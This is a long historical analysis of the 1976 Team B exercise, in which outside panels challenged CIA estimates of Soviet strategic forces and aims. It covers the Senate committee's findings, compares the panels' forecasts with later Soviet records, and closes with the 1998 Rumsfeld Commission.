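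The criticism continued, and most of it now came from the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of business executives, retired officers, scientists and former officials who reviewed the agencies' work. In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter published evidence that the agencies had persistently underestimated the Soviet nuclear threat. At about the same time, the CIA raised its estimate of Soviet defence spending from 6–8% of national output to 11–13%. *Team B* (Pipes, 1986) gives both as reasons for the board's unease. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the panel at the centre of the exercise. His account is the fullest from a participant, but it is openly partisan and gets some dates wrong.

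In August 1975 the board's chairman, Admiral George Anderson, proposed to President Ford that outsiders carry out a "competitive analysis" of the Soviet threat. Colby, supported by the heads of all the agencies, replied that the board should first examine the estimate then being prepared. In a letter to Anderson that December, included in the CIA's *Briefing Notes Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Conflict Through the Mid 1980s* (1975), he politely praised the August proposal as a fine example of the board's independence. According to Pipes, Colby also offered an internal review of the agencies' record on air defence, missile accuracy and strategic objectives. The board's executive secretary later said that this review was so damning that George H. W. Bush, who had since replaced Colby, could not refuse an outside one.

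The board repeated its proposal in April 1976, and by June Bush had agreed. Pulcini adds that Ford was under attack from hard-liners in his own party that year and gave in to the board's pressure. The board, as sponsor, already believed that the estimates were too low. This alone doesn't discredit the exercise, since few people ask for a second opinion on an estimate they trust. But it meant that someone would have to word the question and choose the members carefully.

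### Three panels and one set of data

The board wanted the panels to look for "possible alternative descriptions, explanations and judgments" of Soviet activities, according to its letter to Bush, which the State Department has published. The panels would use the same data as the analysts writing NIE 11-3/8, the annual estimate of Soviet forces for intercontinental nuclear war. These analysts became known as Team A. The name was misleading, as the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978). The analysts came from many agencies, disagreed among themselves, and had started work on a much broader document before the outsiders arrived.

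There were three B teams. One studied the accuracy of Soviet missiles, another studied defences against low-flying bombers, and Pipes's panel studied Soviet strategic objectives. People usually mean Pipes's panel when they say "Team B".

The three groups met on 9 September to compare notes, and the minutes are in the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976). Roland Herbst, of the accuracy panel, said his group thought Soviet guidance instruments were better than the NIE allowed, but he added that nobody had data on the guidance systems of the two newest heavy missiles he was discussing, the SS-18 and SS-19. Charles Lerch and Jim Drake, of the air defence panel, thought American B-52 and B-1 bombers would have great difficulty getting through Soviet defences, and Drake suggested perhaps 10–15% would survive. Drake pointed out that Soviet exercises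 paid less attention to low-altitude defence than one would expect, and Lerch replied that low-altitude exercises were becoming more common. They agreed that they had more data than they could evaluate in the time available.

### The objectives panel

The terms of reference for Pipes's panel were vague about scope. He told the members at their first meeting, on 18 August, that the board had given them no fixed mandate and that this was perhaps just as well. CIA officials had told him to make the strongest case he could if he disagreed with the official estimate, and the members agreed to produce a "lawyer's brief".

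Team B's question was much less open than its scope. *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), the panel's final report, describes the task as deciding whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious, and so more threatening, than the estimates indicated. If so, the panel also had to explain why the estimates were wrong. No panel was assigned to argue that the estimates were too pessimistic.

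The CIA gave Pipes a list of candidates, mostly military officers and defence scientists. He chose two air force generals from the list, John Vogt and Jasper Welch, and proposed nine other people. The agency accepted seven of the nine, including Paul Nitze, who had led the drafting of NSC-68, and Daniel Graham, who had recently retired as head of the Defense Intelligence Agency. Graham had asked the administration in 1974 to correct the estimates' failings. The other five were William Van Cleave, who had served on the delegation to the first strategic arms talks with Moscow; Foy Kohler, a former ambassador to Moscow; the diplomat Seymour Weiss; Thomas Wolfe of the RAND Corporation; and Paul Wolfowitz, a young official at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

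Accounts differ on how much the board influenced these choices. The Senate committee found that board members took an active role in selecting the panels, whereas Pipes wrote that he had never met any of them before and had picked his colleagues himself. The dispute matters less because the panel wrote in its introduction that its members were "deliberately selected" from analysts known to take a more sombre view than the agencies, and that they made every effort to look at the evidence objectively.

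Pipes strongly denied that the panel had reached its conclusions before examining the evidence, and pointed to its work schedule. The minutes of the first meeting, in August, cast some doubt on this. The members agreed that day that the NIE made unwarranted assumptions, including that the Soviet military effort was fundamentally defensive. The staff ordered the panel's library of documents only after the meeting ended. Some members, such as Graham, would have already known earlier estimates well from their government jobs, but the panel's criticism in December was essentially the one it had agreed on in August.

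The panel had twelve weeks, and most members could work only a few days a week. They acknowledged in the report that this was too little time and that the work had suffered.

### The panel's argument

Team B argued that the agencies' estimates described each Soviet missile in detail but hardly discussed why the Soviet Union was building so many. It attributed this to the type of evidence the agencies had. The Soviet Union was a closed society with few human sources, so analysts relied on satellites and listening devices, which gave them "hard" data about weapons but little evidence of what anyone meant to do with them.

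But nobody can interpret a weapons programme without assuming something about its purpose, even if the assumption goes unstated. Pipes later gave the example of someone buying a knife, which means one thing if the buyer is a chef and another if he leads a street gang.

The panel thought such unstated assumptions usually came from the analyst's own society, and called this "mirror-imaging". Americans lived in a commercial democracy that had been safe from attack for most of its history. They thought of war as abnormal and military spending as a burden. According to the panel, the analysts who wrote the estimates attributed the same attitudes to Moscow. They treated Soviet missiles as a deterrent, expected the build-up to slow once the Soviet Union had caught up, and assumed its leaders would rather spend the money on living standards.

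The panel countered this with what it called "soft" evidence, such as Russian history, Soviet military writings and what Soviet leaders told their own officials. It thought Russia had probably invaded other countries more often than they had invaded Russia, and that Soviet military thinking favoured the offensive. It found no sign that Soviet leaders had accepted mutual assured destruction, the American doctrine that nuclear weapons were useful only as a deterrent, because each side could destroy the other in retaliation.

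The panel also had to explain why a country with such aggressive aims had behaved fairly cautiously, usually backing down when a confrontation with the United States threatened. The panel attributed this to military weakness. Under Soviet doctrine, leaders were supposed to act according to the "correlation of forces", the overall balance of military, economic and political strength, so the panel expected them to become bolder as the balance shifted in their favour.

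Ten short papers then applied this reasoning to particular programmes. They covered civilian shelters, protected command posts, the range of the Backfire bomber, and the SS-20, a mobile missile that could be given intercontinental range by adding a stage. The agencies had assessed each programme separately and found none alarming. The panel thought this approach had made them miss the cumulative effect. It concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking superiority in every branch of the military, believed a nuclear war could be fought and won, and might pose a particular threat between about 1980 and 1983.

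The strongest part of Team B's critique is its point about method. The CIA's internal commentary, *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, called the charge that the agencies consistently underestimated the Soviet Union "far too simplistic", but considered the panel's central complaint "close to the mark" because the agencies put too little effort into understanding Soviet motives. The panel could also point to some embarrassing forecasts, such as one from 1964, when the estimators saw no reason to think Moscow wanted to match the number of American intercontinental missiles.

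The explanation of Soviet caution is much weaker, because it makes the theory hard to test. Under the theory, taking a risk, such as intervening in Angola, showed Moscow's ambition, while holding back showed that it was still weak. A country that was cautious by preference would have behaved in much the same way, at least until the balance changed. The panel's discussions show a similar problem. On 8 September the members wondered why the Soviet Union had apparently not developed missiles that fly on a low path to shorten the warning time. Wolfowitz suggested that the Soviet philosophy was to conceal important capabilities. Welch objected that concealment would gain the Soviets little in this case.

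Team B's members disagreed more than their report shows. Graham said that Soviet leaders were building forces to fight a war and got deterrence as a fringe benefit, and Vogt replied that the Soviets would rather avoid war. Pipes recalled heated arguments over the final part, which at one stage seemed likely to need separate majority and minority statements. The members eventually edited it into a consensus, the practice they criticised in the NIEs, and readers saw almost nothing of the dispute.

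### The confrontation and the revised estimate

The panels and Team A, which wrote the estimate, worked apart for about two months and exchanged drafts in late October. On 5 November Pipes's panel and Team A met at CIA headquarters to criticise each other's work. Howard Stoertz, who was responsible for the estimate, let his junior staff speak first. Pipes described some of them as barely out of graduate school, facing generals, former senior officials and professors. By his account, one analyst had just begun criticising the panel's draft when a question left him unable to speak. Stoertz stepped in to help, but the agency still looked bad.

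The Senate committee also criticised the agencies for sending relatively junior specialists against prestigious and articulate opponents. A mismatch like this makes the result hard to interpret. Observers could see that the outsiders debated better, but they couldn't tell from this whether the outsiders were right about the Soviet Union.

The heads of the two teams presented their findings to the board on 2 December. Pipes listened "with mounting disbelief" as Team A gave an estimate that he thought agreed with his panel on every essential point. The board asked a few perfunctory questions. On 21 December Team A and all three panels gave summaries to a large audience of intelligence staff, and Bush signed the revised estimate the same day.

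Pipes believed that Team A had drastically rewritten its draft after the November meeting, and he suspected that Bush had told it to. Stoertz disagreed in a letter to the magazine that published Pipes's account. He said that his team had made some adjustments in response to valid points from all three panels, but that the estimates had been growing grimmer for several years because evidence of a Soviet build-up kept accumulating. Bush wrote in his covering memorandum, which the CIA has released, that the outside experts had had "some effect", but that the estimate was the latest in a series to take a starker tone. The Senate committee also rejected a newspaper's claim that Team B had turned the estimate "around 180 degrees".

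The best evidence for Stoertz's version comes from Team B's own report. In it, Team B conceded that the estimates had become more realistic over the previous two years, and quoted the 1975 estimate, in which the agencies had already asked whether Soviet leaders were seeking some form of nuclear superiority. That doesn't rule out substantial late changes to the 1976 draft, but Pipes's panel was pushing in a direction the agencies were already moving. Pulcini thinks the board's complaints had also influenced the 1975 estimate, so the board may have got some of what it wanted before any panel met.

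Bush then issued another estimate, NIE 11-4-77, on the broader question of Soviet aims. He explained in his covering note, *Memorandum From the Director of Central Intelligence (Bush) to Recipients*, that opinions within the agencies differed widely and that there was "very little hard evidence". The agencies agreed with some of the arguments made by Pipes's panel, including that Moscow had never accepted mutual assured destruction and that its doctrine called for the ability to win a nuclear war. They disagreed about whether Soviet leaders thought they could realistically achieve this. The estimate set out both lines of argument at length without choosing between them.

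### Why the technical panels did better

The exercise used much the same procedure with three panels, so it works as a rough natural experiment. The panels had the same sponsor, access to the same data, similar deadlines and the same opponents. The Senate committee found that the two technical panels had the most rewarding results, because the two sides exchanged views and the panels made a clearly constructive contribution. The third panel's discussions, about objectives, were more controversial and less conclusive, and neither side changed its position much on the broader issues.

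The most obvious difference was in the questions. How close a missile lands to its target is a narrow question with a numerical answer. Even where data was missing, as with the SS-18, both sides knew what data would help. Pipes's panel had to work out what a secretive leadership wanted from speeches, military journals and several centuries of Russian history. One side could read a passage about winning a nuclear war as a plan, while the other read it as something generals say to keep up morale, and satellite photographs could not show which reading was right.

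The panels' members differed too. Pipes says the CIA had little trouble staffing the technical panels because their tasks were so narrow. His own panel needed political judgement, and its members were chosen partly for views they already held. The board and Bush had agreed that it would produce alternatives to parts of the 1976 estimate, but it also spent much of its effort criticising estimates from as far back as the early 1960s. Pipes defended this by arguing that another estimate would do little good if the agency then went back to its old methods. This is a fair point, but analysts who have to defend their predecessors' mistakes are less likely to concede anything about their current draft.

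There were only three panels, and they differed in several ways, so nobody can say exactly how much each difference mattered. But two details suggest that much of the difficulty came from the question of Soviet objectives itself. The committee thought that Pipes's panel, too, had made useful criticisms on certain technical questions, so the same one-sided group did better when the evidence was firmer. And the agencies, with their wide range of views, couldn't agree on Soviet objectives in NIE 11-4-77 either. A more balanced panel would probably not have settled what Moscow wanted, but it could have told readers that the question was still open.

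The committee compared how well the two sides exchanged arguments. It did not assess which panel's conclusions were correct, and experts can have a friendly and productive discussion about missile accuracy but still estimate it incorrectly.

### The leaks

Bush and the board's new chairman, Leo Cherne, had told everyone to keep the exercise secret. The *Boston Globe* described it on 20 October, while the panels were still at work, and the *New York Times* reported it on its front page on 26 December. The Senate committee never found out who had leaked it.

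Pipes denied leaking, and he gave the *New York Times* an interview only after a senior CIA official had encouraged him to. But at his panel's meeting on 2 December, he said he would urge the board to circulate the report as widely as possible, and the members discussed releasing part of it or writing unclassified articles on the same subject. Wolfowitz worried that selective leaks would distort the report and be used to discredit it.

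The publicity came as Jimmy Carter was about to take office, promising a new arms treaty with Moscow and a smaller defence budget. Henry Kissinger, the outgoing secretary of state, dismissed the exercise as an attempt to "sabotage SALT II", the treaty negotiations. The board had proposed the exercise in August 1975, so it can't have been devised as a trap for Carter, but it could still have been aimed at arms control, which Ford's own administration was pursuing. Pipes complained that the press was so busy discussing his panel's motives that hardly anyone asked whether it was right about the Soviet Union. But few people outside the government could have answered that, because the report was secret and the press accounts were garbled.

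### The Senate report

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence published its findings in February 1978, after interviewing participants on both sides and reading the estimates back to 1959. Pipes thought the inquiry was biased because its main drafter, Harold Ford, had recently retired from the CIA and relied heavily on the agency's liaison officer for the panel. The first draft apparently accused the panel and the board of conspiring to reach a conclusion. The committee revised it after Pipes, Nitze and Graham protested, and the published version contains no such charge.

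The committee thought that outside experts had every right to review the estimates and that the B teams had made some valid criticisms. Its main finding was that the objectives panel's composition had "predetermined" the outcome and made the experiment less useful. The panel represented only one part of expert opinion, and officials had supervised it loosely. The committee wanted policymakers to "define the questions, not the answers", and it wanted future outside reviews to use broadly representative groups and follow their agreed procedures more closely.

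It also criticised the official estimate, describing its discussion of Soviet objectives as too brief to be useful. It faulted both documents for concentrating too much on military hardware and largely ignoring the rest of the world. Pipes's panel had itself accused the agencies of defining strategy too narrowly.

Gary Hart, a Democrat, was one of three senators who added their own views. He called the exercise "little more than a camouflage" for a political effort to make the estimates gloomier. He had read the correspondence and thought that some of the board's members cared more about changing the conclusions than about improving the work. He also did not accept that the agencies needed outsiders to supply dissent, since any department could already record its disagreement, and the Defense Department had more people on Team A than the CIA did. He thought the panel had in practice intimidated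 analysts with more balanced views.

The wording of the mandate and the choice of members partly support Hart. But the board had believed for years that the estimates were dangerously wrong, and people who sincerely believe that will also want to change the conclusions. The evidence that the board set up a one-sided review is much stronger than the evidence that it did so in bad faith.

Daniel Patrick Moynihan, also a Democrat, defended the one-sided membership. He argued that the purpose was to find out why earlier estimates had been so misleading, and that critics of those estimates were the natural people to ask. He compared it to choosing sceptics in 1962 to review the "missile gap", the mistaken belief that the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles. He thought competition would force committees to face the weaknesses in arguments they had grown comfortable with. He also expected anyone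 who disliked a panel's findings to call it biased, whoever its members were.

Moynihan is right that an advocate doesn't have to be balanced. But Solarium had three opposing advocates and a president to choose between them, whereas the Team B exercise had no obvious judge. The board heard both sides, but it had ordered the review because it already agreed with one of them, and Bush signed a final estimate that Team A had written. Moynihan also assumes in his comparison with the missile gap that the estimates were wrong, which was the point in dispute.

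Malcolm Wallop, a Republican, attacked the committee's decision not to judge which side was correct. He argued that the quality of an estimate depends above all on its accuracy, so nobody could assess the competing estimates without considering the Soviet Union itself. He suspected that the committee's views on substance had influenced its comments on procedure anyway. His preferred remedy was more competition, with separate teams each making the best case the evidence allowed.

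This is a good objection to any claim that Team B's report was worthless. A panel chosen for its opinions may have the right opinions, and only evidence about Soviet forces and plans could show whether this one did. But the committee could still judge the procedure. In 1976 Bush and Ford needed to know how far the secret data supported the gloomier view, and they could have predicted that these members would say it did. Readers therefore learned little from the members' agreement, although their specific arguments and evidence could still be useful.

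### The later reforms

Pulcini calls the exercise overtly politicised, but treats it as one episode in a reform that continued after it. Carter abolished the advisory board in 1977. His intelligence director, Stansfield Turner, set up a National Intelligence Council to coordinate the estimates and chose Robert Bowie, Eisenhower's former State Department planner, to head it. Policymakers had been asking for influence over the questions since the Nixon years, and they got it when the National Security Council began formally setting the schedule and topics.

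The analysts also adopted some of the panel's ideas. Stoertz, who had faced the panel's criticism in November 1976, wrote ten years later that the estimates had improved since his time. Analysts were paying more attention to Soviet military doctrine, and he gave the B teams some of the credit. The agencies also consulted outsiders more often, but as advisers instead of competitors, and chose people with a broader range of views.

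## Team B's judgements compared with later evidence

Senator Wallop wanted the Senate committee to judge the competing estimates by their accuracy, but in 1978 there was little evidence for doing so. Since then, the CIA has released the objectives panel's report, the panel's ten-year forecast period has ended, and some Soviet records have reached Western archives.

Most of the comparison below rests on two studies. In *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, Raymond Garthoff, a former American official, reviewed the panel's forecasts and concluded that virtually all its criticisms of the NIEs were wrong. He was hardly neutral, since in 1978 he had criticised the panel's way of inferring Soviet intentions, but many of his points concern things that can be counted. In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, Podvig (2008) used the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the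 Communist Party's secretary for the defence industry from 1974 to 1990. The papers include missile test results and silo records that the agencies did not have in 1976.

### The forecasts

The table's judgements on accuracy and air defence come from the two technical panels, and the rest come from the report of Team B, the objectives panel.

| Question | The B teams, 1976 | The agencies' estimates | Later evidence |
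|---|---|---|---|
| Backfire bomber | Perhaps 500 built by early 1984, with a possible role against the United States | Mainly for use against Europe and China | 235 by 1984 (Garthoff) |
| Accuracy of the first SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 missiles with several warheads | Better than the agencies allowed | About 470 metres in 1974, about 400 after 1976 | 650–700 metres (Podvig) |
| Air defence | One member suggested that 10–15% of American bombers would survive | Extensive, but weak against American bombers | Never tested in war; ineffective, according to Garthoff |
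| Finding submarines without using sound | Success possible within ten years, and perhaps already achieved | Little potential for success within ten years | The threat did not arise (Garthoff) |
| Directed-energy weapons | A research effort "difficult to overestimate" | Covered, with less emphasis | Team B overestimated it (Garthoff) |
| Defence spending | Civilian needs placed no real limit on it | Economic pressures would restrain it | Leaders had just cut back the rate and did not raise it for nine years (Garthoff) |
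| SS-16 mobile missile | The programme would "continue apace" | It would stay small | None deployed (Garthoff), though Moscow had planned about 260 (Podvig) |

Team B's Backfire forecast was more than double the true figure for the forecast date. The Space Review puts total production at almost 500, so the panel predicted about the right number but far too early. It made a more serious mistake about the bombers' purpose. Team B argued that 500 Backfires, together with a shorter-range aircraft called the Fencer, would be more than the Soviet Union needed for targets near its borders. The Soviet Union eventually built about that many Backfires and divided them between medium-range bombing and attacks on ships.

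Both the agencies and the accuracy panel overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles. Analysts measure accuracy as the radius of a circle in which half the warheads should land, so a smaller number means a more accurate missile. The agencies' original estimate of 470 metres was already too low, but the panel thought it should be lower still, and later estimates fell to about 400 metres. A warhead's power to destroy a hardened silo falls roughly with the square of this radius, so at 700 metres it has about a third of the effect it would have at 400.

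The mistake grew when the Soviet Union began testing improved versions in October 1977. American analysts credited them with an accuracy of 220–280 metres, while Soviet planners worked with 350–400. In 1981 the agencies thought a well-executed Soviet strike could destroy 75–80% of the Minuteman missiles, the main American land-based force. Podvig calculated that the Soviet Union did not reach that capability until 1991, and then only barely. This "window of vulnerability" worried many American politicians in the late 1970s and early 1980s, until a presidential commission reported in 1983 that a disarming Soviet attack was virtually impossible. In 1985 analysts revised their estimate of the SS-19's accuracy from about 220 metres to about 390, close to the Soviet figure. The missiles may have been less accurate than the Soviet records suggest, because the test flights covered about 6,300 kilometres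 and a flight to the American missile bases was 8,000–9,000.

The air defence panel's judgement is the hardest to check because nobody flew the mission. Garthoff left both technical panels' reports out of his review, but he rejected a related idea that the objectives panel took seriously, that the SA-5 anti-aircraft missile could also shoot down ballistic missiles.

Team B had one good argument about spending, but it was weaker than the panel thought. A source who had seen the Soviet military budget for 1970 reported a figure twice the American estimate, and the panel took this as further proof that the armed forces had priority in the economy. American intelligence already knew roughly how many missiles the Soviet Union had, so the new figure mostly raised analysts' estimates of what those forces cost, and higher costs give leaders more reason to economise.

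The SS-16 missile is the strongest case in the panel's favour. The agencies expected a small programme, but Soviet records show that Moscow planned a fairly large one in the mid-1970s. Moscow then found the missile unsatisfactory and agreed to give it up in the SALT II negotiations, so the agencies were closer on the outcome even though the panel was closer on the plan.

Garthoff is also a little hard on the panel when he treats warnings as failed forecasts. For example, Team B wrote that the Soviet Union could quickly turn its SS-20s into intercontinental missiles. The Soviets never did so, but that doesn't show that they couldn't have. Still, a warning about what could happen is of limited use to an official deciding how much to spend on preventing it.

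### How the panel treated missing evidence

The panel's reasoning about submarines shows a habit that could mislead an analyst on almost any subject. The Soviet Union had less hope of destroying American missile submarines than any other part of the US nuclear force. Navies normally find submarines by listening for them, but Soviet scientists had been working on other methods since the 1960s, such as detecting a submarine's magnetic field or wake. The agencies had seen a large research programme but no working system.

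Team B found it "difficult to understand" why the Soviet Union had not deployed a system, given how much it was spending. Team B then suggested that the Soviet Union might already have deployed one without the agencies noticing. It hardly considered the simpler explanation that the research had not worked.

Finding no sign of a secret system is evidence against its existence when analysts would probably have found one if the system were there. Suppose they think there is a 30% chance that the system exists, and a 50% chance that they would have spotted it by now if it did. Before they look, there is a 15% chance that the system exists and escapes them, and a 70% chance that there is no system. If they then spot nothing, their estimate should fall from 30% to about 18% (15/85). It should fall to about 4% if they had a 90% chance of spotting a real system, but only to about 28% if they had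 a 10% chance.

So finding nothing is normally evidence that a system doesn't exist, though it may be weak evidence. Even if the Soviet Union could hide a system perfectly, the estimate should stay at 30%. It could rise only if analysts were more likely to see signs of a system when there was none than when there was one, which is hard to imagine here.

In the panel's defence, heavy spending is a real reason to start with a higher estimate, and the panel thought American analysts understood the technology too poorly to recognise success. It also admitted that it could not forecast the programme's chances, and sensibly asked for a thorough review by neutral scientists. But it wrongly complained that the agencies had put the chance at zero. They had written that the Soviet Union had "little potential" for success within ten years, which was a good forecast.

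American intelligence agencies had had a similar argument before. In 1958 and 1959 the Soviet Union stopped testing its intercontinental missile for a long period. Air Force analysts thought the Soviets had finished the missile and were already deploying it. The CIA, Army and Navy thought the tests had run into trouble. The pause was consistent with both explanations, so by itself it did little to show which was right. But deployed missiles need launch sites, which satellites could photograph, and in 1961 the photographs showed almost none. The true number was four, while a 1957 estimate had allowed for up to 500 by that summer. Analysts who suspect that something is hidden can make progress by asking what else would have to be visible if they were right.

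### The agencies' own record

Some officials took the panel's criticism seriously. In a comment the CIA has released, one official wrote that he fully agreed with a staff paper that called the panel's report "a disturbing portrayal of the intelligence record". He wanted a task group to study Soviet grand strategy and state clearly where interpretations differed.

The record was mixed and depended heavily on the period. In 1964 the agencies expected the Soviet Union to have 400–700 intercontinental missiles by mid-1970, but it had 1,371. They made similar mistakes for several years, largely because they assumed that Moscow would be satisfied with enough missiles to deter an attack. This explanation is very close to Team B's complaint about mirror-imaging, which was right for these years.

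But the panel's history of the estimates began in 1962, just after the agencies' worst overestimate, the missile gap. By the mid-1970s they were overestimating again. A 1989 CIA review, which Podvig cites, examined forecasts of how many warheads Soviet land-based missiles would carry by the mid-1980s. The agencies forecast 7,000 to 14,000 in 1974 and 6,500 to 9,000 over the next five years, while Soviet planners were aiming for 6,200 to 6,500. Garthoff thinks the low estimates of the 1960s had made the agencies more worried in the 1970s. If so, the agencies had already overcorrected the error that the panel was trying to correct.

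### Soviet plans and intentions

The panel mainly assessed what Soviet leaders wanted, and the later evidence on that question is less direct. In the early 1990s, under a contract from the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, John Hines and two colleagues collected interviews with senior Soviet officers who had worked on military planning. According to Podvig, the interviews strongly supported the view that Moscow had not been seeking the ability to strike first or to fight a nuclear war. Retired officers had obvious reasons to say this, and Podvig thinks such testimony needs support from documents.

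The documents he found support the same conclusion. Around 1970 Soviet leaders argued over whether to keep their vulnerable missiles, which would be useful only if fired first, or to pay for missiles that could survive an attack and be used to retaliate. They chose a strategy of retaliation, then spent heavily on guidance systems that would work after a nuclear attack, on mobile missiles, and on early-warning radars and satellites.

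A defender of Team B could answer that a country planning to fight and win a nuclear war would want all of these things too. But a country that meant to destroy American silos would also have badly wanted the guided warhead the Soviet Union was developing, which would have made its missiles much more accurate. The Soviet Union considered deploying it in the late 1970s, but didn't. It also left about 40% of its own silos with very little protection as late as 1985. Podvig thinks the build-up came mainly from the inertia of a military industry that nobody in Moscow could restrain, though he does not call the build-up benign.

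Missile records can't show everything that Soviet leaders believed. Garthoff knows of no evidence that they ever thought they could win a nuclear war, though he accepts that the question cannot be fully resolved. The panel also expected that growing Soviet strength might lead Moscow to challenge vital Western interests directly within ten years. The invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 was bold, but the United States had not treated that country as vital. Ten years after the report, Mikhail Gorbachev was calling for radical disarmament.

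The State Department's analysts did better than Team B with the same secret data. In a dissent to the December 1976 estimate, they doubted that Soviet leaders expected any strategic gain over the next ten years that would substantially change Soviet behaviour. They also denied that Moscow was pursuing a war-winning position as a practical goal. No B team had the job of developing this view. Garthoff thinks the government needed a more imaginative "Team C".

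### Pipes's defence

In his 1986 article, Pipes argued that his panel's motives had no bearing on whether it was right. He compared the panel to a doctor who diagnoses a fatal illness. A sensible family might doubt the diagnosis and find another doctor, but would not accuse the first one of ill will. He also complained that people had confused the claim that Moscow sought superiority with the claim that it was about to attack.

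To argue that the panel was right, he first cited what Soviet officers wrote for one another in the military press, which he considered official because censors controlled it. Journals such as *Military Thought* discussed how to win a nuclear war and explained how a pre-emptive strike could decide one at the start, but paid almost no attention to mutual assured destruction. He also noted that the Soviet Union had deployed eleven new strategic systems in the 1970s, while America had deployed one. He thought the new Soviet missiles, given their size and accuracy, could only be meant to destroy the American deterrent, and that air defences and civilian shelters made no sense for a country that had agreed to remain vulnerable. Finally, he quoted the physicist Andrei Sakharov, who had helped to build the Soviet hydrogen bomb and warned in 1975 that missiles with several warheads made a first strike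 more attractive.

Pipes believed that events in Washington had also vindicated him. He thought the later estimates were far better than those his panel had criticised. By his account, studies under President Carter also concluded that the Soviet Union was developing the ability to strike first, and in 1980 Carter adopted a strategy that prepared for a long nuclear war.

He was right that a claim's truth doesn't depend on the motives of whoever makes it, but later evidence contradicts the part of his claim about weapons. The missiles he thought could disarm the United States were not accurate enough to do so. Sakharov's warning was about the advantage to "either side", so it is weak evidence about Soviet aims in particular. Officials who came to agree with the panel did not have the Soviet records, so their agreement shows little beyond the panel's influence.

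The argument about Soviet doctrine is stronger, and people still make it. In 2025 the National Institute for Public Policy published a set of extracts, *Intelligence Report of Team B*, and argued in the introduction that mirror-imaging still distorts American assessments of rivals. On this view, Team B got some numbers wrong but understood how Soviet strategists thought.

This is partly correct. Soviet officers did write about fighting and winning, and by January 1977 the agencies agreed that Moscow had never accepted mutual assured destruction. But Garthoff says the panel's stronger statement, that ideas such as parity played no noticeable role in Soviet military thinking, is demonstrably untrue.

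The inference from officers' writings to leaders' intentions is much weaker. In 1961 American analysts had secret editions of *Military Thought*, supplied by the spy Oleg Penkovsky, in which officers argued about whether a general war would be short or long. The analysts still concluded that Soviet leaders did not want one. Planning for war is part of an officer's job. By 1980 the United States had its own plans for fighting a long nuclear war, which Pipes regarded as a way of making deterrence credible. He didn't allow that Soviet plans might have had the same purpose.

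Howard Stoertz, who had led the official estimate in 1976, wrote in reply to Pipes's article that Soviet behaviour since 1977 cast doubt on its thesis. Pipes answered that Soviet writers had stopped boasting about victory largely because publicity about Team B had shown their leaders how much harm the boasts did. That may be true, but if Pipes took boasts as evidence that Moscow thought it could win and explained their absence as discretion, nothing Soviet officers published could count against his thesis.

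### Why a fair process can still be wrong

The accuracy panel worked well with the agencies' analysts, and the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence praised their exchange, but the panel pushed the estimate further from the truth. Pipes's panel, whose members were chosen for their gloomy views, was right about the missile forecasts of the 1960s and about the agencies' neglect of Soviet motives. The fairness of a review's process therefore needs to be tested separately from the truth of its conclusions.

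A sponsor can test a review process by asking whether the panel would report that the official estimates were sound, or too gloomy, if the evidence pointed that way. The sponsor can ask this on the day the members are appointed, while it can still act on the answer. Testing accuracy means waiting for events, and one success is not enough, because a panel of committed pessimists will be right whenever the danger turns out to be greater than the official view. If the White House had accepted the proposal for an outside review in 1966 and appointed such people, the Soviet missile build-up would soon have made them look very wise, but the same people would have been badly wrong in 1957 and again in 1976.

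## Later reviews modelled on Solarium and Team B

American officials and legislators returned to the Solarium and Team B models after the Cold War. A commission reported on missile threats in 1998, Pentagon staff wrote a rival analysis of Iraq's links with al-Qaeda in 2002, and in 2019 Congress's Cyberspace Solarium Commission set three teams to work on cybersecurity. The organisers all wanted to challenge accepted views, but each left out a step. The missile commission had no opposing team, the Iraq analysts gave the other side no chance to respond in front of decision-makers, and the cyber commission heard its teams but did not choose between them.

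### The Rumsfeld Commission, 1998

In November 1995 the intelligence agencies estimated that, for the next 15 years, no country beyond the major declared nuclear powers would acquire a ballistic missile able to threaten the contiguous 48 states or Canada. Many Republicans in Congress wanted to build a national missile defence at once. According to Garwin (1998), in *What we did*, much of their discontent with the estimate arose because it gave them no reason to build one. Richard Garwin, a physicist with decades of experience in missile defence, later sat on the commission they set up.

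The commission was the second outside review of the estimate. A panel under Robert Gates, a former CIA director, had already examined it and found "no breach of the integrity of the intelligence process", as quoted by PBS. Mitchell reports a colleague's suggestion that the new commission was a "Team C", since the Gates panel had been the Team B and had largely agreed with the CIA. A sponsor who keeps ordering reviews will eventually get one it likes, so the earlier review is a mild reason for caution about the commission's result.

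Donald Rumsfeld, who had been defence secretary during the Team B exercise, was the chairman. Republican leaders nominated six of the nine members, including Paul Wolfowitz, who had sat on Team B itself. Democratic leaders nominated Garwin, the defence analyst Barry Blechman and General Lee Butler. The group was still much broader than Pipes's panel. Garwin thought the planned missile defence would not work, and said so in the *New York Times* within weeks of signing the report.

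Congress asked for an assessment of "the nature and magnitude of the existing and emerging ballistic missile threat", according to the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States' *Executive Summary* (1998). It did not ask what to do about the threat. The commission's defenders thought this was a fairer question than the one behind the 1995 estimate. The Heritage Foundation's *The Rumsfeld Commision Corrects Faulty Assesment* accused the Clinton administration of framing that estimate to get a reassuring answer. The accusation had some merit, since the estimate's main conclusion left out Alaska and Hawaii, which a North Korean missile could reach first. But Congress's question had a gap too, because it left the commissioners to decide whether a "threat" meant what a hostile state could do or what it probably would do.

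The commission's members had six months and hundreds of briefings from the agencies. Garwin says they first asked what a country would need in the 1990s to build an intercontinental missile, then looked for facts that supported or contradicted the idea that someone was building one, rather than collecting all the facts and then interpreting them. Mitchell cites a *Washington Post* report by Michael Dobbs that the commission's main estimate came from asking engineers at American contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Boeing, how long they would need if they started from the position of a country like Iran. Team B would have called this mirror-imaging, because American engineers may not notice how much they know that Iranian engineers would have to learn.

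The commissioners reported on 15 July 1998. They agreed unanimously that North Korea and Iran could each acquire missiles capable of striking the United States within about five years of deciding to do so, and Iraq within ten. American officials might not know about the decision for several of those years. The commissioners argued that newer missile states did not need American standards of accuracy and safety, could get extensive foreign help, and had become better at hiding their work. North Korea had apparently tested its medium-range No Dong missile only once, in 1993, before deploying it and selling it abroad.

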